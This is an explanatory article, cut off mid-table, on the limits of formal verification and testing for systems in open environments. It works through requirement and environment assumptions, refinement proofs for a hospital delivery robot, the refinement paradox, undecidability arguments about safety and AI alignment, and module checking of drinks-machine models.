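# Why formal methods and testing cannot guarantee the safety of systems in open environments

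## What a formal guarantee says, and what makes a system open

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing computer systems and proving facts about them. An engineer writes down precisely what a program or circuit must do, then proves that the design does it in every case the description covers. Software usually checks each step of the proof. In testing, engineers run the system on chosen inputs and look at the results. Both methods have a good record. Most large chip makers use proof on their designs, and researchers have proved the correctness of a C compiler and several operating-system kernels.

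An open system operates among things its designers do not control, such as traffic, weather, patients or other companies' software. A proof about such a system assumes some facts about its surroundings, and testing covers only some of the situations those surroundings can produce. The system can therefore harm people even if the proof is valid and it passed every test.

### Requirement, specification and assumption

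*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The environment is everything outside the system that can affect it or be affected by it, which here means the turnstile mechanism and the visitors. A requirement is something people want to be true in that environment. In this example, the zoo wants the number of entries never to exceed the number of coins paid.

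A programmer cannot work directly from that sentence, because the computer cannot detect an entry. It receives one signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can send back a lock or unlock signal. A specification describes what the system must do only in terms of events like these, which occur at its boundary with the environment.

To get from the requirement to a specification, Jackson and Zave use facts about the turnstile:

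- A visitor has to push the barrier to a halfway position before it carries them through, so pushes and entries alternate, and entries can never outnumber pushes. If the computer keeps pushes from outnumbering coins, it keeps entries from outnumbering coins too.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked, as long as lock and unlock signals alternate. So the computer can prevent a push by locking.
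- Hydraulic damping leaves at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. The computer therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after a push has used up the last coin.

The resulting specification requires the computer to alternate between lock and unlock signals. It must unlock only when there is a coin in credit, and within 250 milliseconds of a payment. It must lock only when no credit remains, and within 760 milliseconds of the credit running out.

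Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the general relation as

E, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S the specification, E the set of statements about the environment, and ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. R has to follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so any fact the argument relies on has to appear in E. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. The statements in E go by the name of domain assumptions or environment assumptions.

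R and S express wishes, and the builders can make S true by building the right machine. E is a claim of fact that programming cannot make true. Suppose the damper wears out, so that visitors can push 500 milliseconds apart. A computer that locks after 700 milliseconds still satisfies its specification, but people get in free. Jackson and Zave prefer a computer that delays the lock signal within its limit, since another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. That design works more smoothly but depends more on the damper.

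The zoo had a second requirement, that anyone who has paid can enter. No machine can strictly satisfy it, because a police cordon or the people ahead in the queue might keep the visitor out. Jackson and Zave settle for requiring that the machine will not prevent entry. Weakening a requirement in this way is common and reasonable, but what is proved is then weaker than what the customer first asked for.

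A claim that the finished turnstile does its job thus has several parts, and they need different kinds of support:

| Claim | At the turnstile | What can support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The running program satisfies S | The lock signal goes out within 760 ms | Proof about a model of the program and its computer |
| E and S entail R | If pushes stay 760 ms apart, entries never exceed coins | Proof |
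| E is true | Damping really does keep pushes 760 ms apart | Measurement, inspection, maintenance |
| R is what people want | Unpaid entry is what the zoo cares about | Judgement of the people concerned |

Formal verification of code establishes the claim in the top row. The entailment between E, S and R can also be proved, though many projects never write it down. The other two claims are about the world and what people want.

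Even a proof about code is, strictly, a proof about a model, which is a mathematical description of the real thing. Jackson explains that this should worry programmers less than people who write requirements, because engineers have built the computer so carefully that its manual describes its behaviour well enough for practical purposes. Nobody has done that for a road or a hospital ward. A keyboard's circuitry is designed to leave no doubt about whether someone hit a particular key, but there can be real doubt about whether one car hit another. Knowledge of E has to come from people who know the setting. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, finds that checking requirements depends heavily on such knowledge. Zave, describing her later work with Jackson, goes further and says that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

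### Correct, reliable and safe

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. According to the official accident report (copy at the University of Bielefeld), the aircraft came in about 20 knots faster than the recommended speed. Its right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres past the threshold, and its left gear touched down 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilot tried the wheel brakes after the first contact, but they did not work. The ground spoilers (panels on the wings that help press the aircraft onto the runway) and the thrust reversers stayed locked until the left gear came down, because the system that released them depended on compression of the shock absorbers. The wheel brakes depended instead on the wheels turning at a rate equivalent to 72 knots, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday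 14 September 1993*. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank, and burned. The first officer and a passenger died, according to a summary at the University of Bielefeld.

O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from the textbook *Software Engineering*, reports that the inquiry found no errors in the control system and that the braking software had operated according to its specification. The lock on the reversers was meant to prevent reverse thrust in the air, which is catastrophic. But software cannot directly detect that an aircraft has landed, so the designers used compressed shock absorbers and spinning wheels as signs of it. For nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway without showing all the signs. In Jackson's terms, the software satisfied S while E was false. The braking logic was one of several causes, along with the storm and the aircraft's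 high speed.

Correctness, then, is a relation between a system and its specification. Reliability is the continuity of correct service over time, which engineers can measure, for instance as failures per thousand landings. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm in the world. The Warsaw software was correct, but the landing was not safe. A system may also be safe but unreliable, like a lift that breaks down twice a week but always stops at a floor with its doors open. Dependability is a wider term that covers all of these along with security, and means the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. *Engineering and Software Engineering* argues that judging a radiotherapy system requires looking outside the computer to see whether patients receive the prescribed dose at the prescribed place.

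Logicians use the word "safety" in a much narrower sense. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) defines a safety property as one that, if violated, is violated at some particular instant. TLA, the Temporal Logic of Actions, is a language for stating how a system's state may change over time. "The value *c* always equals 0" is a safety property because once *c* takes another value, nothing that happens later can make the statement true. "*c* eventually equals 1" is not a safety property because, however long one waits, *c* may still become 1.

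Safety properties in this formal sense have little to do with harm. "Entries never exceed coins" is a safety property, even though nobody gets hurt if it fails. Lives may depend on "the fire alarm eventually sounds", but it is not a safety property. Adding a deadline makes it one, because the alarm would miss the deadline at a definite moment. An engineer who has proved all the safety properties of a design has shown that the listed events cannot happen in the model. The proof does not show that the list contains the events that injure people, or that the model resembles the place where the system will run.

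### Three ways of being open

In *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001) call a system closed if its own state completely determines its behaviour, and open if its behaviour depends on its interaction with an environment. Abadi and Lamport emphasize that neither an open system nor its implementor controls the environment.

Abadi and Lamport give the example of a circuit whose input wires should carry a 0 or a 1. If a wire carries a voltage of 1/2, the circuit will not produce an output in the intended range. They therefore use an assumption/guarantee specification, which constrains the system only while the environment satisfies an assumption. If the environment keeps the assumption through step *n*, the system must keep its guarantee through step *n* + 1, so the system may not fail before the environment does or in the same step. After the environment has broken the assumption,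 the system may do anything and still count as correct. This assumption has a slightly different status from Jackson's E, which is something engineers claim to know about the world. Abadi and Lamport's assumption is a condition in a contract, and if the condition fails, the contract still holds but no longer protects anyone.

People call systems open for at least three reasons, and these bring different difficulties.

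A system may be open just because it takes inputs. The difficulty is then the number of cases, since each environment induces a different behaviour, as *Module checking revisited* puts it, and all of these behaviours have to satisfy the requirement. A lift controller must work for every order in which passengers might press the buttons. That can take a lot of checking, but the designers know what the buttons are, and an algorithm can sometimes cover every order. A chess program is open in this way and hardly in any other, because it cannot control its opponent but the rules fix every legal move.

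People may also not fully know the environment, and the system may not fully observe it. Jackson writes that any general statement about the physical environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Checking every listed input does not cover an input that nobody listed. Jackson also imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment does not report who pressed a button or who left, so the controller receives the same signals whether or not it should cancel. No program can satisfy the requirement unless someone adds sensors or changes the requirement. Installing a system can also change the facts on which its designers relied. Jackson writes that such changes are notoriously hard to predict for traffic patterns and human habits, and that an assumption about the environment may eventually prove false in these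 cases.

The third kind of openness is change, during use, in a system's parts and in the other systems it works with. Rushby (2017), in *Automated Integration of Potentially Hazardous Open Systems*, considers systems that discover each other while running, such as several medical devices on one patient. If each device's safety is guaranteed without assumptions about its environment, the combination is safe too. If the guarantees depend on assumptions, each device becomes part of the others' environment, and a person or program has to prove anew that each device satisfies the others' assumptions. If a device doesn't satisfy them, a monitor or wrapper around it can sometimes block the cases that cause trouble.

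Combining two devices can also create hazards that neither has alone. A surgical laser and an anaesthesia machine may each be safe, but the laser can start a fire in the enriched oxygen that the anaesthesia machine supplies. Once engineers know about the hazard, they can deal with it, for instance by disabling the laser while the oxygen flows, but the hard part is thinking of it. The example also gives some reason to doubt that many devices are safe without assumptions. The laser on its own was safe only in ordinary air, and its makers may never have thought to write that down. Abadi and Lamport hold that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment, which suggests that claims of unconditional safety often depend on a condition nobody has noticed.

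A sorting routine, unlike a robot working among people, is closed in Kupferman and colleagues' sense, because once the list is in memory, the routine's own state determines everything that follows. Its specification is that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order, and for most purposes that is also the requirement. A proof about the routine must still assume that comparing two items gives consistent answers and that no other program alters the list during the sort. But such assumptions are few, and most concern other software, about which programmers can also prove things.

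A delivery robot in a hospital corridor must never drive into anyone. Suppose it travels at 1 metre per second, starts braking 0.2 seconds after its sensor reports a person, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 0.2 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, and stops 0.7 seconds after the report. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres. Together they close a gap of 1.57 metres, so an engineer can prove that a sensor is good enough if it reports everyone who comes within 1.6 metres.

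The proof assumes that the sensor detects everyone at that distance, that the floor gives enough grip for braking, and that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. A child running at 3 metres per second reaches the robot while it is still moving, and so might a person who steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead. The designers can make the robot slower or give it a better sensor, so that the proof needs only weaker assumptions, which are more likely to be true. But the proof will still depend on assumptions about how fast people move, where they appear and how much grip the floor gives.

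For a system like this robot, engineers have to work out which parts of a safety claim they can prove and which they must support in other ways. Those other ways include measurement, tests, monitoring in operation, limits on where the robot may go, and an assurance case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

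## How specification, refinement and proof carry a requirement into code

In this example, the hospital delivery robot has a simpler requirement than before. It must never run into anything standing still. It now drives at 2 metres per second, and its brakes still slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It can take up to 0.5 seconds to react, including the wait for the next sensor reading, the calculation and the delay before the brakes act. The engineers want a program for the robot's computer and a proof that the program meets the requirement. They work in stages, and each stage after the first has a proof obligation, a statement they must prove before moving on.

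| Stage | For the robot | Proof obligation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | Never hit a stationary obstacle | None; people judge whether this is what they want |
| Specification | At every reading, brake if the nearest obstacle is 2 m away or less | The specification and the environment assumptions together entail the requirement |
| Design | Keep only the shortest distance in each scan and compare it with 2 m | The specification allows everything the design does |
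| Code | A loop over the sensor's readings | The design allows everything the code does |

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) separates verification from validation with two questions from the software engineer Boehm. Verification means checking whether engineers are building the product right, and validation means checking whether they are building the right product. The obligations in the table belong to verification, while judging the requirement itself belongs to validation.

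### Writing the specification

Stating rules precisely can show that they conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a self-driving car may be unable to pass it without breaking one of the rules.

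A proof based on a contradictory specification can be worthless, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) wrote a specification in which one variable must equal both 0 and 1. They report that most tools for B, a formal method used in industry, will rate it "100% proven". B doesn't check whether a suitable value exists until someone writes an implementation, which is impossible for this specification. Some security certifications require a formal specification but no formal implementation, so the contradiction could go unnoticed. Jaeger and Hardin point out that writing even a dummy implementation is enough to rule this out.

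### Proving that the robot stops in time

The 2 metres in the robot's specification come from its stopping distance. If the robot's speed is *v*, its reaction time is *t* and its braking rate is *b*, it covers *vt*, or 1 metre, before it starts to brake. Braking takes *v*/*b*, or 1 second, at an average speed of *v*/2, so the robot covers another *v*²/(2*b*), which is also 1 metre.

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 2 m

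For a stationary obstacle, the robot may therefore keep driving only if the latest reading shows the nearest obstacle more than 2 metres ahead. Otherwise it must brake until it stops.

To prove that a robot following this rule never hits anything, engineers look for an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Let *d* be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The invariant here is

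*d* > *v*²/(2*b*)

In words, the robot always has more room than it would need to stop if the brakes came on now.

- **At the start**, the first reading is more than 2 metres, and braking from full speed takes 1 metre.
- **While driving**, the robot has just had a reading of more than 2 metres. It covers at most 1 metre before the brakes can act on the next reading, so more than 1 metre remains.
- **While braking**, each metre the robot travels reduces *d* by a metre. It also reduces the remaining braking distance by a metre. Both sides of the inequality shrink equally, so it stays true.
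- **Once stopped**, the robot has *v* = 0 and *d* > 0, and nothing moves.

Since *v*²/(2*b*) is never negative, *d* is always greater than zero, so the robot never touches the obstacle. The argument holds for journeys of any length because it covers each kind of step once.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a more general version with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their robot can steer along curves and accelerate at up to *A*, and the distance it needs is

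*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*At*²/2 + *vt*)

With *A* = 0, this is the stopping distance worked out above. If the delivery robot could accelerate at 1 metre per second every second, it might reach 2.5 metres per second before the brakes came on and would need about 2.69 metres to stop. Mitsch and colleagues used the same invariant and left the speeds, rates and times as symbols, so engineers can reuse the proof for another robot by putting in its numbers.

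The proof for the delivery robot relies on these assumptions:

- **Braking:** once the brakes act, the robot slows by at least 2 metres per second every second until it stops, whatever its load and whatever is on the floor.
- **Detection:** the sensor reports every obstacle in the robot's path that is within 2 metres, and never overstates the distance.
- **Reaction time:** no more than 0.5 seconds pass between one reading and the moment when the brakes can act on the next.
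- **Stationary obstacles:** nothing in the path moves, and nobody puts a crate down in front of the robot.
- **Speed:** the robot never exceeds 2 metres per second.
- **Starting position:** more than 2 metres are clear at the first reading.
- **Geometry:** the distance runs along the robot's path, from whichever part of the robot would touch the obstacle first.

In the notation of the turnstile example, the braking rule is S, these assumptions are E, and the requirement R follows from S and E together.

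Engineers can replace an assumption with a weaker one, but this usually has drawbacks. If obstacles may move at up to 1.6 metres per second, one can come 2.4 metres closer while the robot stops, so the robot must start braking when an obstacle is 4.4 metres away instead of 2. The guarantee also becomes weaker. For moving obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues prove "passive safety", which means that the robot will be standing still in any collision, though a person can still walk into it.

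### Refining the specification into code

The braking rule describes what the computer must do but leaves open how. Refinement is the step from such a description to a more detailed one. Abadi and Lamport treat a program as simply a very detailed specification. For them a specification is a formula that is true of some possible histories of the world and false of others. A detailed specification Sₗ implements a specification S if

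Sₗ ⇒ S

is true of every history. In other words, S already allowed anything that can happen under Sₗ.

Engineers can refine in stages because implication is transitive. If the code implies the design and the design implies the specification, then the code implies the specification, so nobody has to compare the code with the specification directly. Jaeger and Hardin note that definitions of refinement generally also let engineers split a problem into parts and refine each part separately.

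They illustrate a single refinement with a machine that stores numbers and reports the largest. In the specification, the machine keeps the whole set S of numbers it has received. In the implementation it keeps one number *s*, and replaces it whenever a larger one arrives. To compare the two, Jaeger and Hardin write down how their memories correspond:

*s* = max(S ∪ {0})

The proof obligations are that this equation holds at the start, that storing a number preserves it, and that both machines give the same answer whenever it holds. At the start S is empty and *s* is 0. When a number *n* arrives, the specification adds it to S and the implementation changes *s* to *n* if *n* is larger, so the equation still holds. A user may ask for the maximum only after storing something, and by then *s* is the largest member of S.

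The delivery robot's design can apply the same idea to the minimum. The specification refers to the nearest of all the obstacles in a scan, but the design keeps only the shortest distance found so far. Suppose the code goes through 360 readings in a loop. The proof must show that after *k* readings the stored number is the smallest of those *k*. This is true after one reading, and each pass through the loop preserves it, so after 360 readings the stored number is the smallest of all. If a programmer's mistake ended the loop after 359 readings, the last step of the proof would fail. A tester might not notice the mistake unless an obstacle appeared only in the final reading.

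Real projects may cover only some links in this chain. Mitsch and colleagues report that another group had used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that a C program implements the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known method for avoiding obstacles. That group argued on paper that the algorithm keeps a moving robot safe. Mitsch and colleagues proved this safety claim by machine, and they regard the two results as complementary. But the proofs are in different tools, so someone still has to check that both are about the same algorithm.

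Software can also do some of the design work. As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe it, a synthesis tool takes a model and a specification and either produces a control strategy that satisfies the specification or gives evidence that none exists.

### Refinement does not discharge the assumptions

Write E ▷ M for an assumption/guarantee specification with assumption E and guarantee M. Abadi and Lamport prove a corollary about refining such a specification. Let Mₗ be a more detailed guarantee, and let E be a safety property in the logicians' sense. Engineers first show that E and Mₗ together imply M. They then show something similar for unfinished histories, including those in which the environment has just broken E. From these two facts it follows that

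(E ▷ Mₗ) ⇒ (E ▷ M)

The same E appears on both sides. For the robot, engineers apply the corollary first from the code to the design, then from the design to the specification. They then know that the robot brakes when it should as long as E holds. The proof gives them no new reason to believe E, and neither would more stages of refinement. If a worn brake slows the robot by only 1 metre per second every second, the robot needs 3 metres to stop while running the same correct program.

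A more detailed design may also rely on facts that earlier designs did not need to state. Abadi and Lamport allow for this with conditional implementation, in which Mₗ implements M only given a further formula G. Their examples of G include a law of nature, such as that time never runs backwards, and the relation between low-level and high-level data. For the robot, that relation might be that a sensor value of 200 stands for 2 metres. Designers of a closed system can easily add such facts to its specification, but Abadi and Lamport note that this can be difficult for an open system. So the list of assumptions may grow on the way to the code, and engineers have to track the additions. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the most significant barrier to certifying a system is making sure that the assumptions from earlier stages of development agree with the formal model.

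Refinement can also lose a property unrelated to E. Jaeger and Hardin specify a machine that returns either true or false each time someone calls it, and both answers are always acceptable. A program that always returns true is a correct refinement, and so is one that returns the digits of a private key, true for each 0 and false for each 1. The specification allows every answer, but after 256 calls the caller knows 256 digits of the key. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits a 1989 paper by Jacob with showing that a correct refinement may fail to keep information secure. This problem is now called the refinement paradox.

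Refinement can break confidentiality because it removes possible histories. If every history the specification allows is free of collisions, then so is every history that remains. Confidentiality, however, depends on comparing histories. An observer must not be able to work out the key from the answers, so there must be other histories in which different keys produce the same answers, and refinement can remove them. Logicians call a property of a whole set of histories, such as confidentiality, a hyperproperty. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives an example in which a program starts to leak a secret after a programmer replaces a simple shared data structure with a correct refinement of it.

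If the specification lets the delivery robot pass a bed on either side, an ordinary refinement proof would accept a design that chooses the side according to the patient's diagnosis. Several remedies for such leaks exist, but all require additional proof work. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) uses a stricter definition of secrecy that leaves less freedom in the specification, so that any refinement preserves secrecy. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines a stronger kind of refinement, which must carry certain security conditions over from the abstract system to the concrete one. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) works out conditions under which refinement is secure in one framework.

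### The argument from logic

Some writers argue that safety proofs face a deeper obstacle in logic itself. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given control program would ever drive a robot into a wall. For any program X, we could write a control program that keeps the robot parked while X runs and drives it into the wall if X halts. Checking that control program would therefore show whether X halts, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

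Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, use essentially this construction. Rice proved a related theorem in 1953. If a property concerns what a program computes rather than how it computes it, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI models and conclude that no program can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether its outputs will always pass a given test of acceptability.

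A second argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic and a mechanical way to check proofs, some true statements cannot be proved. Kang and Kim note that some of these unprovable statements are claims that a particular program is safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws on both Rice's theorem and Gödel's.

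Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a version based on information. The Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI system as a string *x*, which contains the input, the output and the policy the output should obey. P(*x*) means that the output does obey the policy. Hasan's theorem is that, in any fixed sound theory, there is no proof of a statement of the form

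P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*

once *n* is large enough. To see why, imagine a program that searches through all proofs until it finds one of such a statement, and then prints the *x* in it. The program has to contain the number *n*, which takes only about log *n* digits, so for large *n* the program is much shorter than *n*. But then a short program prints *x*, and K(*x*) is not greater than *n* after all.

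The theorem is sound, but it does not imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant cases above a certain complexity. The theorem rules out proving both that *x* obeys the policy and that *x* is complex, but a verifier only needs to prove that *x* obeys the policy. For example, a log of a million random distance readings, with the delivery robot's response to each, may have no description much shorter than itself. A program can still check line by line that the robot braked at every reading of 2 metres or less. As Kang and Kim mention in another context, even a theory with basic arithmetic can prove every true instance of a relation that a program can decide. Hasan's practical advice to attach a proof to each output does not depend on the mistaken conclusion.

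The theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel limit what a single method can do for all programs. Engineers need a proof for only one program, and they can choose which program to write. Kang and Kim call it a misreading to infer from undecidability that no particular program can be proved safe. They advise building a system so that its safety is proved before deployment. The robot's braking code goes through a fixed number of readings and then makes one comparison, so it always halts. If someone proposed a controller that had to finish running an unknown program first, the engineers could reject it or put a time limit on that program.

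Melo and colleagues similarly propose, in the same paper that argues for undecidability, building AI systems from parts and operations already proved acceptable and limiting how many steps a system may run. They would also check each output before it leaves the system and substitute a harmless one if it fails, though they admit that this may make the system less accurate. Luckcuck likewise recommends designing autonomous systems with verification in mind and using few components that are hard to analyse.

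Real computers have finite memory, which some people raise as an objection to the undecidability results. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle a checker could examine them all. Kang and Kim, and Melo and colleagues, accept this but consider it no help in practice, since a memory of 1,000 bits already has about 10³⁰¹ states. A proof that uses an invariant avoids the problem because it does not go through the states one at a time.

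Engineers who design for proof may have to give up a program that works well because they cannot prove it safe. The approach also does little for existing software that was not designed for proof. Because of undecidability, tools that check such software must sometimes stop without an answer, raise false alarms or need a person to supply an invariant.

The environment sets a different limit, which remains even for a program with a short and complete proof. Kang and Kim list four conditions under which a proof of safety applies to a deployed system. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the underlying theory must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must express what people mean by it, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system. They describe the last two as questions "of another kind", which the proof cannot settle.

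If the robot's engineers had a device that could answer any mathematical question, including whether any given program halts, undecidability would no longer prevent them from checking every proposed controller. They would still have to measure how well the robot's tyres grip the floor outside the hospital kitchen after someone has mopped it, because the device could not work that out.

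## How open systems are verified against an unknown environment

The proof about the delivery robot relied on a list of assumptions about floors, sensors and obstacles. Engineers can also use formal methods while assuming much less. They describe every move the environment could make, then try to prove that the system meets its specification whichever of those moves occur. Often no system could meet the specification in every case, so engineers look for the weakest assumption about the environment that makes a proof possible.

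### Two drinks machines

The usual tool for this work is a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a finite model to check whether a stated property is true. Ordinary model checkers don't distinguish choices made by the system from choices made by its environment. Kupferman and colleagues use the example of two drinks machines to show why this distinction can matter.

Both machines boil water, serve tea or coffee, and start again. The automatic machine picks the drink itself, while the push-button machine lets the customer pick. An engineer wants to know whether tea always remains possible, meaning that from any point in the machine's operation there is some way to reach serving tea.

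The answer is yes for the automatic machine, which can still pick tea after serving coffee a hundred times in a row. It is no for the push-button machine, which will never serve tea if none of its customers like tea. An ordinary model checker reports yes for both, because the machines have the same states and the same possible steps between them. It treats the customer's choice as one the machine could make.

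Similarly, a hospital might want its delivery robot to always be able to return to its charger. Suppose the only way back is through a door that staff open and close. An ordinary model checker reports that the robot can always return, because there is a possible future in which someone opens the door. But if the staff lock the door and go home, the robot is stranded.

### Properties of every run and properties of possible futures

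Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all of its runs do. "The robot never touches an obstacle" is an LTL property.

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the whole tree of possible futures. In CTL every temporal term comes with either A, "on every path", or E, "on some path". With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the property of the drinks machines is

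AG EF tea

In words, from every point on every path, some path eventually reaches tea. A richer logic, CTL\*, lets engineers combine these terms more freely. For instance, E(GF charger) means that on some path the robot keeps returning to its charger forever.

For LTL properties, such as the robot's collision property, the ordinary model checker gives the right answer even for open systems. An LTL property must hold on every path, so an environment that rules out some paths cannot make it false. *Module checking revisited* explains that engineers need to check only the "maximal environment", which leaves every choice open. The ordinary checker can give the wrong answer for properties that claim something is possible, like the one about tea, because the environment can remove the path that made it possible.

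### Module checking

Kupferman and colleagues define module checking to handle these properties. They divide the model's states into system states and environment states. In the push-button machine, boiling water, serving tea and serving coffee are system states, and "choose" is an environment state. They then unfold the model into an infinite tree of possible futures. At each environment state, the environment may cut off some branches but must leave at least one. The system passes only if the property is true in every tree that this pruning can produce.

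For the drinks machine, an environment is an endless queue of customers, each of whom likes tea, coffee or both. The first ten customers can have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of tastes. If every customer likes only coffee, all the branches that lead to tea disappear, so the machine fails the check that tea always remains possible. It also fails the check of the negation, because if every customer likes both drinks, no branches disappear and tea always remains possible. In module checking, a system may therefore satisfy neither a property nor its negation.

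A program can check the tea property without going through the infinitely many trees one at a time. Kupferman and colleagues give an algorithm that starts by marking the states in which the machine serves tea. It then marks any system state with at least one marked next state, and any environment state whose next states are all marked. It repeats this step until no new states are marked. Tea always remains possible if every state the machine can reach is marked.

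In the push-button machine, "choose" is an environment state, so it gets a mark only if all its next states have one. Coffee is one of those states and has no mark, so "choose" doesn't get one. Boiling leads only to itself or to "choose", and coffee leads back to boiling, so no other state gets a mark and the answer is no. In the automatic machine, "choose" is a system state, so one marked next state is enough. Marks spread from "choose" to boiling and then to coffee, so the answer is yes.

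This algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the model, just as an ordinary check does. For CTL and CTL\* properties in general, however, Kupferman and colleagues prove that module checking is much harder than model checking:

| Properties | Ordinary model checking | Module checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
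| CTL\* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| "Possible" and "always possible" | Linear time | Linear time |

A problem in PSPACE needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. EXPTIME allows running time to grow exponentially, roughly like 2ⁿ for an input of size *n*, and 2EXPTIME allows growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For *n* = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, but 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. The classes describe worst cases, and most of the difficulty comes from the length of the formula. If the formula stays the same, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the system, so engineers may still be able to check a short property of a large system.

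### Games and hidden information

Kupferman and colleagues point out that module checking amounts to an infinite game between the system and its environment. The environment tries to make the property false, and a correct system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. According to *New results on pushdown module checking with imperfect information* (2011), researchers generally formulate the verification of open systems as two-player games. The marking algorithm fits this description because it requires only one good move on the system's turn, but on the environment's turn it requires every move to be good for the system.

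Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a language for stating what a group of players can bring about in a game. Researchers long believed that module checking was a simple case of checking ATL properties. Jamroga and Murano, in *Module Checking for Uncertain Agents*, report that this belief was wrong and had discouraged work on module checking. Unlike strategies in ATL, the environment's decisions in module checking are permanent and may leave several options open instead of picking one.

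Jamroga and Murano illustrate the difference with a coffee machine in which one unit brews coffee and another adds milk. The claim "if customers never order black coffee, the brewer can make white coffee on its own" is false because the brewer has no milk. An ordinary model checker still accepts it, because the model permits orders for black coffee, so the "if" part is false and the whole statement counts as true. Module checking also covers the case where customers never order black coffee, so it rejects the claim.

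The environment in these games can see the system's complete state, but real customers rarely can. *Module checking revisited* describes a sandwich machine whose customers cannot see whether the ham and cheese are fresh. Their choices can't depend on freshness, so a check should include only environments that make the same choice in situations customers cannot tell apart. A machine can pass this check even though it would fail if customers could see inside.

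Hidden information makes no difference for LTL properties. CTL module checking remains EXPTIME-complete, but hidden information can make the running time grow exponentially with the size of the system as well as the length of the formula. The model of a system with many components is already exponentially larger than the components. *Module checking revisited* therefore calls the problem "rather intractable" for properties that require something to be possible.

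Hidden information can also limit what customers get from a system. Jamroga and Murano add a reset button to their coffee machine and suppose customers cannot distinguish an error from a cup waiting for milk. Customers who always press reset after an error must also press it whenever a cup is waiting for milk, so they never get white coffee. Jamroga and Murano also extend module checking to systems whose own parts observe only some of the state, such as a robot that relies on sensors. A strategy for such a system must use the same action in any two situations the system cannot distinguish.

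### Why "E implies M" is too weak

Sometimes no system can work correctly in every environment. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes a queue that takes in values on one side and passes them on at the other. It may send a new value only after the receiver has acknowledged the last one. In a detailed design, the queue reads the acknowledgement signal in one step and sends the next value in a later step. If the receiver changes the signal between the two steps, the queue may send a value when it shouldn't. In real hardware, an input that changes at the wrong moment can also put a circuit into a "metastable" state, in which its output is unpredictable. A specification that required the queue to work properly despite such inputs would be difficult or impossible to implement.

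Abadi and Lamport therefore give the queue an assumption/guarantee specification. With assumption E and guarantee M, the obvious way to write it is

E ⇒ M

But this formula applies to a whole history, so it is true if E is false at any point in that history. Suppose the delivery robot is specified not to hit anything, on the assumption that the floor stays dry. On Monday morning it hits a trolley on a dry floor, and that evening someone spills a bucket of water. The spill makes the assumption false for the whole history, so E ⇒ M is true and the robot has satisfied its specification.

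In a stricter form, M must last at least as long as E. Abadi and Lamport's own form, E ▷ M, is stricter still, because M must last one step longer. The table shows what each form allows if the environment first breaks E at step 5:

| M first fails at | E ⇒ M | M lasts as long as E | M lasts one step longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
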